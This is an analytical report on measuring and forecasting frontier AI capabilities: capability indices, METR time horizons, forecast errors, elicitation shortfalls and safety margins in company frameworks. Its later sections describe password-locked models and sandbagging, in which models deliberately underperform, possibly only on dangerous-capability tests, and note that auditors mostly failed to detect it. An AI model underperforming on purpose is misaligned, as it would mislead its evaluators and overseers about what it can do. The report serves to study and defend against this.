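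The four-skill version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did. It also gives a separate frontier for each skill. In September 2026, the leading models were above every human group, including committees of experts, on the science skill, but still behind individual experts on the puzzles.

The scores alone could not determine these frontiers. Repeated fits settled on different skills until the analysts assumed that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each release in a model family probably improves on the one before. The second assumption matters most for the newest models, which set the frontier but have the fewest scores, so part of their estimated progress comes from the assumption itself. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, and some forecast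 dates for AI overtaking people moved by months or years as a result.

Saturation also causes problems here. Nobody had run the main question-answering tests on a model newer than mid-2024, so estimates of the current frontier on that skill are mostly guesswork. The four-skill version sets a minimum score to account for guessing but no maximum to account for faulty questions, so it treats a plateau at 93% as a sign of extreme difficulty.

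Epoch AI has also moved its own index to a Bayesian model. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry says the reasons were better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between AI models. An analyst who has a range of plausible values for each AI model can state the probability that a new release really is ahead of the previous leader, instead of treating any higher score as a new frontier.

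A few days later, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raised a problem with clipping, which replaces a score of 100% with a slightly lower one that the statistics can handle. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, clipping to 99.9% instead of 99% raises the capability implied by that score by 0.58 units, about a year of progress, although the other benchmarks limit the effect on the index. The models with perfect scores are mostly the strongest ones, so the choice of clipping value can change the estimated frontier without changing the rest of the ranking.

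### METR's measures

METR's time horizons are another way of avoiding saturation. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success on a task to the logarithm of the time people take to do it. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon has no maximum value, but once a model completes nearly all the tasks, its horizon depends on extending the curve beyond the longest of them.

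*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports a modelled index called the MCI alongside the time horizons. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new tasks, some of which would take people far longer than any in the original set.

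Some tasks have no automatic answer key. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A time horizon measured on coding tasks is weak evidence about the frontier for this kind of judgment, so an index that combines coding and judgment tasks depends heavily on how much weight each gets. Testers also have less experience eliciting judgment than code, so poor set-ups could account for some of the difference in performance between the two kinds of task.

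### A forecast from February 2025

Once models are on a common scale, a forecaster can extend the trend on that scale and convert the result back into benchmark scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. The difference between two models' Elo ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model's answers to the other's. The forecast has two steps:

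rating = c × release date + d

score = sigmoid(e × rating + f)

They fitted the first equation only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the second to all models, assuming that the relationship between rating and benchmark score is the same for strong and weak models.

To choose this method, they tested six approaches on 38 models with results on six older benchmarks. They divided the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the frontier models in the next one. Predicting an Elo rating from the release date, then a score from that rating, gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. Replacing Elo with a summary of each model's other benchmark results worked slightly better, with an error of 8.2 points, but many frontier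 models lacked the necessary results. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are a poor guide to how accurate a forecast would be a year ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. Their low-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench used 17 models in a simple scaffold with three tools, 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecasts added the best publicly reported scores. The gap was already large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, a difference of 1.2 logits. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, and a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline. It had only a low-elicitation forecast because no results from well-elicited agents were public.

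The table compares these forecasts with the results at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI recorded them. It also includes the median forecast of 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
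| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best results fairly test only the high-elicitation forecasts. A simple scaffold with an ordinary model of the time might well have scored about 54% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best results would not show it.

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 87%, six points too high, perhaps partly because Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100%. If faulty questions put the ceiling at 90% to 95%, the forecast scales down to 78% to 83%, which includes the actual result. This correction is rough, because a lower ceiling would also have changed the curve fitted to the earlier scores. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain why scores stopped near 80%, because the models it had run had, between them, solved 87% of the problems at least once.

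The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, the larger error whether measured in points or in logits. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that their two forecasts for this benchmark were close together and suggested that people had put far less work into eliciting Cybench performance. If so, even the best scores in their data were well below what the models could do, which made the 2026 forecast too low as well. The survey respondents also forecast too low, but for different reasons. Some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

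On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached it about a year earlier than the central forecast, although their score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. An interval of almost eight years is hard to prove wrong and not much use for planning. METR, which supplied the RE-Bench scores, said it had put little effort into elicitation, so this forecast probably started too low as well.

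The survey also covered OSWorld, a test of computer use, where the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, and FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The FrontierMath forecast was close to the recorded score, but the faulty questions described earlier had lowered that score, so a forecaster could predict it accurately and still misjudge what models can do.

### When elicitation improves along the way

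As the errors on Cybench and RE-Bench suggest, a trend in scores has the right slope only if the average gap between the scores and what systems can achieve stays constant over time. A fixed token budget makes progress look too slow, and improving scaffolds make it look too fast.

Suppose the frontier rises by one logit a year. From year 0 to year 2, scaffolds improve quickly and the shortfall drops from 0.9 logits to 0.1. After that, there is little left to gain and the shortfall stays at 0.1. An analyst who has only the scores from years 0 to 2 sees them rise by 1.4 logits a year and projects that rate forward.

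| Year | True frontier | Shortfall (logits) | Observed score | Analyst's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.9 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.5 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1 | 48% | 57% |
| 4 | 73% | 0.1 | 71% | 85% |

The trend fits every observation perfectly, but by year 4 it is 12 points above the true frontier. Its predicted date for models reaching 80% is about seven months too early. Using only the best scores would not help, because the best scaffolds improve too.

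Now suppose the shortfall stays at 0.9 for the first three years, because hardly anyone works on the benchmark, and then drops to 0.1 in year 3. Observed scores rise by one logit a year before the drop, which is the correct rate, and the trend predicts 29% for year 3, but the actual score is 48%. Cybench may have followed this pattern.

Evaluators can separate the two kinds of progress by running old models in new scaffolds. In the table, the year 0 model would score about 4% in the year 2 scaffold instead of 2%, which shows that 0.8 logits of the rise came from elicitation. The analyst could then forecast the frontier at one logit a year and treat the remaining shortfall as a separate quantity that can shrink only to zero.

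Researchers cannot always re-test old models when they change their methods. When METR (2026) moved its time horizons to a new task set and new testing software, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR also skipped models that had been far from the frontier at release, since they would hardly affect the trend. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, so this change of method did not create much artificial progress.

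Changes in elicitation matter when judging claims that AI progress has sped up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of the acceleration in AECI, Anthropic's benchmark measure. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains much of the increase, but has no decisive evidence. Better elicitation would also make such a measure rise faster, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

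### Growth curves that agree about the past

Even a perfectly consistent series of scores doesn't determine how AI will progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's task results, using a Bayesian model that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty. One curve assumes steady growth in ability, which makes time horizons grow exponentially. Two allow growth to speed up, and the fourth levels off. All four fit the data about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals in brackets.

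| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

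Two curves can agree closely at first and then diverge widely. For example, suppose the time horizon doubles 3t times in t years on one curve and 2.5t + 0.25t² times on another. Over the first two years, the curves never differ by more than a quarter of a doubling, or 19%, which is smaller than the usual uncertainty in a single model's horizon. After six years, the first gives 18 doublings and the second 24, so their forecasts differ by a factor of 64.

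The intervals in the table assume that the chosen curve is correct. Someone who reports only the steady curve would give the date of the 125-year horizon to within about two and a half years, but a different curve can move the central date by that much or rule out reaching that horizon at all.

Longer records show that progress clearly sped up once. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used in the fit. Three of the four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently due to reasoning models. This doesn't contradict the reanalysis of METR's data, because that reanalysis mainly uses models released after the acceleration. The data since then don't show whether growth is still speeding up. The ECI and the time horizon also aren't independent measures, because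 the ECI includes METR's time horizons as one of its benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration.

More recent scores favour the faster curves for now. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are about 0.84 units apart on their scale and 20 points apart on the published index, so this rate is roughly 13 points a year. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the frontier would reach about 166 in November 2026 at that rate. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 that month, around seven months ahead of the old trend. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has refitted the index with new data, but the score was also above Epoch AI's later trend for reasoning models.

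### The units of the time horizon

A straight line on METR's chart means that each tenfold increase in task length takes the same time to achieve, but the increases may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to convert the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model family that improves at a steady pace would therefore extend its time horizon quickly between 2 and 30 minutes, and a forecast based on that period would be too optimistic.

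The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of four months, that would shift forecast dates by about five months. The doubling time could also be biased if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the longer tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

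Even the definition of an 80% time horizon is disputed. The reanalysis with four growth curves distinguishes the horizon for tasks of average difficulty for their length from the horizon for tasks picked at random. Some tasks are far harder than others of the same length, and these lower a model's average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis estimates an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and less than one minute for tasks picked at random, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

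METR replied that its method is closer to the version for random tasks, because it fits its curve to every attempt at every task. A statistician who works with METR had also used a Bayesian model, but his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's rather than many times shorter. He suggested that the difference came from tasks whose length METR had only estimated. Those estimates are noisy, and if a model treats them as exact, the noise appears as variation in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had finished them. The claim that METR overstates the 80% horizon by a factor of ten therefore looks too strong, but nobody can determine the right figure without more human completion times for long tasks.

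Converting an index into a time horizon adds a further source of error. Ho and colleagues fitted

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

which implies that an error of 0.1 units in capability changes the horizon by about 45%. Extending their trend to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with data from inside two companies. At 80% success, the horizons Naam derives from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months.

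Naam is right that nobody should read a converted index as the length of real job a company can hand over today. But the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the frontier. Staff use AI with whatever instructions and context they happen to provide, so the internal figures include a shortfall that a well-run benchmark is designed to remove. Real projects are also messier than benchmark tasks, and better elicitation might not close that part of the gap. To separate these two effects, a company could give its agents the best available set-up on a sample of its real projects and measure how much of the 33-fold difference remains.

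## Testing an estimate and setting a safety margin

A model's true frontier is unknown, because an untried set-up may always do better than those already tried. Analysts can therefore test their estimation methods only indirectly, by simulating scores from a frontier they chose, re-testing an old model with newer methods, or using models in which researchers have hidden a known ability.

### Simulated scores

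In a simulation, the analyst picks a true frontier, draws shortfalls and noise at random, and generates as many scores as the real data contain. The analyst then estimates the frontier from the scores alone. Repeating this a thousand times shows how far off the estimates are on average and how often a stated 90% interval contains the true frontier.

The table gives results for four simulated worlds, all with a true frontier of 62%. The first is the running example. The best-score column shows the highest of 50 scores, on average, and the other two columns show what each method would give with unlimited data.

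| Simulated world | Best of 50 | 90% level | One-sided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 68% | 62% | 62% |
| Three times as much noise | 82% | 71% | 62% |
| A fault in every test that costs half a logit | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| A one-logit improvement that only 5% of testers use | 64% | 46% | 39% |

As an estimate, the best score is least accurate when noise is high and most accurate when only a few testers have found the technique that matters. The one-sided model fails when few testers have found it, because the scores then skew in the opposite direction from the one the model assumes. With only 50 scores, the model would also do worse under high noise than the table suggests, as simulations by Aigner and colleagues showed.

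Simulations are good for ruling out methods. If an estimator can't recover the frontier from data that fit its own assumptions, we have no reason to trust it with real scores. Passing is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the method works under conditions the analyst invented. It helps if a colleague chooses those conditions and keeps them secret until the analyst has made the estimate.

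### Re-testing a fixed model

Real data can reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate. The analyst estimates a model's frontier from early scores, then tests the same model again after elicitation improves. Only the elicitation changes in this test, whereas Zhang and colleagues checked their curves against later models.

The numbers below are invented. Each model's early scores came from four scaffolds, with enough runs to average out most of the noise. The analyst assumed the shortfalls were independent and half-normal, with a scale of 0.6 logits.

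| Model | Early scores | Estimated frontier | Level with a 5% chance of being too low | Re-test a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 55%, 58%, 60% | 64% | 71% | 69% |
| B | 30%, 33%, 35%, 36% | 40% | 49% | 46% |
| C | 70%, 74%, 78%, 80% | 82% | 86% | 87% |

The estimates were too low on average, although only Model C passed its 5% level. The analyst expected the frontier to average about 0.15 logits above the best early score, but the re-tests averaged 0.44 logits above it. For each model, the analyst had given a frontier as high as the re-test result a probability of 11% or less. Either typical shortfalls are larger than 0.6 logits or the early scaffolds shared a fault. Until the analyst finds out which, it is reasonable to add the difference between the expected and re-test averages, about 0.3 logits, to the next model's estimate.

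Re-tests are much better at revealing that an estimate was too low than that it was too high. If Model A had scored only 61% in the re-test, its frontier could still be 64%, because the new methods may also fall short of it. An estimate becomes less believable if several skilled teams repeatedly fail to reach it, but no single failure refutes it.

Both tests must also use the same budget and the same version of the model. A token limit is safer than a dollar limit, since prices may have dropped between the tests. A frozen model can't train on leaked questions, but an agent with internet access might find answers published since the first test. Open-weight models are the most practical choice, because their makers can't withdraw them.

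OpenAI in effect re-tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 when it changed two settings, which raised the score by 1.4 logits. If shortfalls had a scale of 0.6 logits, a shortfall that large would occur only about 2% of the time. Re-testing a random sample of old models could settle the right scale, but this result can't, because it is a single case that became known for its size.

### Models with a hidden ability

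In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. The hidden skills included writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. The score with the password gave the model's true level, so the researchers could measure how much of it an elicitation method recovered without the password.

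Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and on tasks with long answers, one was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others.

Recovery failed or stayed incomplete in several cases:

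- On explaining faults in code, the models remained well below their true level even after training on good demonstrations.
- Demonstrations from a weaker model often left a large gap, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3, for which Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
- With no demonstrations, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability only if the model already found some right answers for itself. In mathematics, where the weak behaviour almost never produced one, it did much worse.

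The second and third failures matter most for advanced models. If a model's hidden ability exceeds what its testers can do, they can't write good demonstrations and may not recognise a good answer in order to reward it. The experiment may also be too easy, since unlocking took two to four times as much data in a small test with models that had the lock from the start of training.

### Underperforming on purpose

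*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusing a request for safety reasons. A developer could train a model to sandbag, or the behaviour could arise from what the model has learned.

The main later experiment is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a contest run at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to work out which ones. Using transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

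Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity hardly matters for estimating a frontier, because one example is unlikely to teach a new skill. The higher score is therefore the better estimate, whatever the reason for the lower one.

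But training on a demonstration didn't work when it came from a task where the models had nothing to hide, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found much the same. An evaluator therefore needs at least one correct answer to the kind of question that matters, and access to train the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that fine-tuning already brings out hidden abilities where evaluators have the weights. Outside testers often don't have the weights.

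Taylor and colleagues also caution that a lock built by training may be easier to remove than underperformance that comes from a model's own goals. Their ten models, five of them from a practice round, are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

All the estimators in this field assume that shortfalls vary between attempts, so that some attempts come close to the frontier. Sandbagging breaks this assumption, because a model that holds back may do so by the same amount every time. If the model in the running example held back by one logit, every score would drop by one logit and so would every estimate. The one-sided model's estimate of the frontier would be 38% instead of 62%, and more tests would only narrow the interval around 38%. Agreement between quite different scaffolds is normally good evidence that a model is weak, but it would not be in this case.

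The shortfall could also be largest on the tests that matter most. A model that deliberately underperforms only on tests of dangerous abilities would score normally on ordinary benchmarks, so an analyst who estimated typical shortfalls from those benchmarks would choose far too small a margin. Because a statistical correction can't solve this problem, the evaluator has to change the model, for example through fine-tuning, or find other evidence that its scores reflect its abilities.

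### Three numbers for a decision

Anyone acting on an estimate needs to know which kind of mistake it guards against. A lower bound is a level the model has been shown to reach, such as the remeasured score of its best set-up, and it supports the claim that the model can do something. A central estimate is the analyst's best guess at the frontier, which suits planning and forecasting. An upper bound is a level that, given the evidence, it is reasonable to think the model can't exceed. A company needs an upper bound if it wants to release a model without extra safeguards on the grounds that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

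The three are easy to confuse because the same tests can produce all of them. A score of 60% doesn't show that a model is below a danger level of 75%, because the score is a lower bound on what the model can achieve and the comparison requires an upper bound.

OpenAI used the distinction in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early evaluations, the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI strengthened security and paused internal uses of the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after further evaluations, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have kept using the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

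Caution has drawbacks, however. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring requires about 20% more computation. A margin so wide that no model could pass would also prevent evaluators from telling dangerous models from harmless ones.

### What the safety frameworks require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to measure what an attacker could get out of a model. They use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses, and they fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. The company treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If a model sandbags, OpenAI will either find a method that overcomes it or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. The framework gives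 no method for calculating that bound. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the document.

In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, the margin is an alert threshold meant to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google can test more often or move the threshold if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. It accepts that others may work much harder at elicitation than its own evaluators, and that this calls for conservatism. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google, so it also uses evidence from its own work.

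Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer in scale and gave 1% of compute as an example figure for elicitation. In a review of its first year under that policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. It judged the risk from these lapses to be low. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. From October 2024, the company instead had to match the effort it expected from attackers and estimate informally how further progress would change the results. The main text of the current version has no specific rule for elicitation or buffers. Anthropic publishes its evidence and reasoning in regular risk reports.

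The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is the most explicit about margins. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what attackers could realistically do and reduces the risk of deception by the model. They must also include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, later gains in capability and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

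All four acknowledge the problem, but none now gives a figure for the margin. Anthropic's reason for dropping its buffer is sound, since a precise number without evidence creates unjustified confidence. But without a number, outsiders can't check whether a margin was large enough. The EU's reference to past accuracy suggests a solution, because a published record of re-tests would provide the missing evidence.

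### Are upper bounds running out?

A benchmark can support an upper bound on capability only while models still fail tasks that are easier than the dangerous one. METR's time horizon tasks were close to saturation by early 2026. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the upper end of the confidence interval was about 60 hours.

Anthropic had the same difficulty deciding whether that model could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It concluded that the model could not, based partly on a survey of 16 of its own researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that ruling out this capability with confidence is becoming harder and takes more subjective judgment than it would like.

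One response is to build harder tests, as METR did in its November 2026 update, but the cost grows with task length. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of expert work, or nearly $1 million at $300 an hour, and models may master the tasks before the test is ready. Testing models on unsolved problems doesn't require timing people, and nobody can leak the answers in advance. However, a problem stops being a fair test once someone publishes a solution, and a model's failure to prove a theorem is weak evidence about whether it can help make a weapon.

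Other evidence could replace benchmarks. Trials that compare people working with and without AI come closer to measuring real danger, but they can take months, and by then companies have released newer models. Expert judgments could be more credible if they came from outside auditors with access to a company's internal evidence rather than from a survey of its own staff. For research automation, Anthropic now also considers whether AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed. That measure has no maximum score, but it may give little warning if the speed-up is already under way when it is detected.

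A more basic reply is that developers don't need an upper bound if they don't rely on the model being too weak to cause harm. They can assume that it has the dangerous ability and show that their safeguards would contain it. This seems the right default for abilities close to a threshold, and OpenAI did this with Astra before its evaluations were complete. The difficulty then moves to the safeguards, which also have to hold against attackers more skilled than the testers. Upper bounds remain useful for smaller models and for abilities that are still far off. For the leading models, the pessimists are probably right that benchmark scores alone will seldom be enough.

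### A sample report

This invented report covers a fourth model, D. The model's developer has decided to add safeguards unless it can rule out that D could reach 75% on a private test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 400 private questions, separate from those used to tune the set-ups |
| Budget | $10 and 5 million tokens per attempt, one answer, no internet access |
| Attempts | Four set-ups from two teams, five runs each: 8,000 attempts costing at most $80,000 |
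| Check for sandbagging | One set-up included fine-tuning on 20 correct demonstrations and scored no higher than the best of the others |
| Average scores | 52%, 57%, 61% and 63% |
| Estimator | One-sided model with half-normal shortfalls and a scale of 0.6 logits |
| Lower bound | 61%, the best average minus an allowance for noise |
| Estimate before margin | 66%, with a 5% chance that the frontier is above 73% |
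| Margin | 0.3 logits, from the re-tests of models A, B and C |
| Estimate after margin | 73%, with an upper bound of 79% |
| Sensitivity | A scale of 0.9 logits with no margin gives an upper bound of 78% |
| Next test | In six months, or sooner if a much better scaffold appears |

No set-up came within 12 points of the 75% threshold, and without the margin the upper bound would also have been below it. The margin from the earlier re-tests raises the upper bound to 79%, so the developer can't rule out a score of 75% and adds the safeguards.
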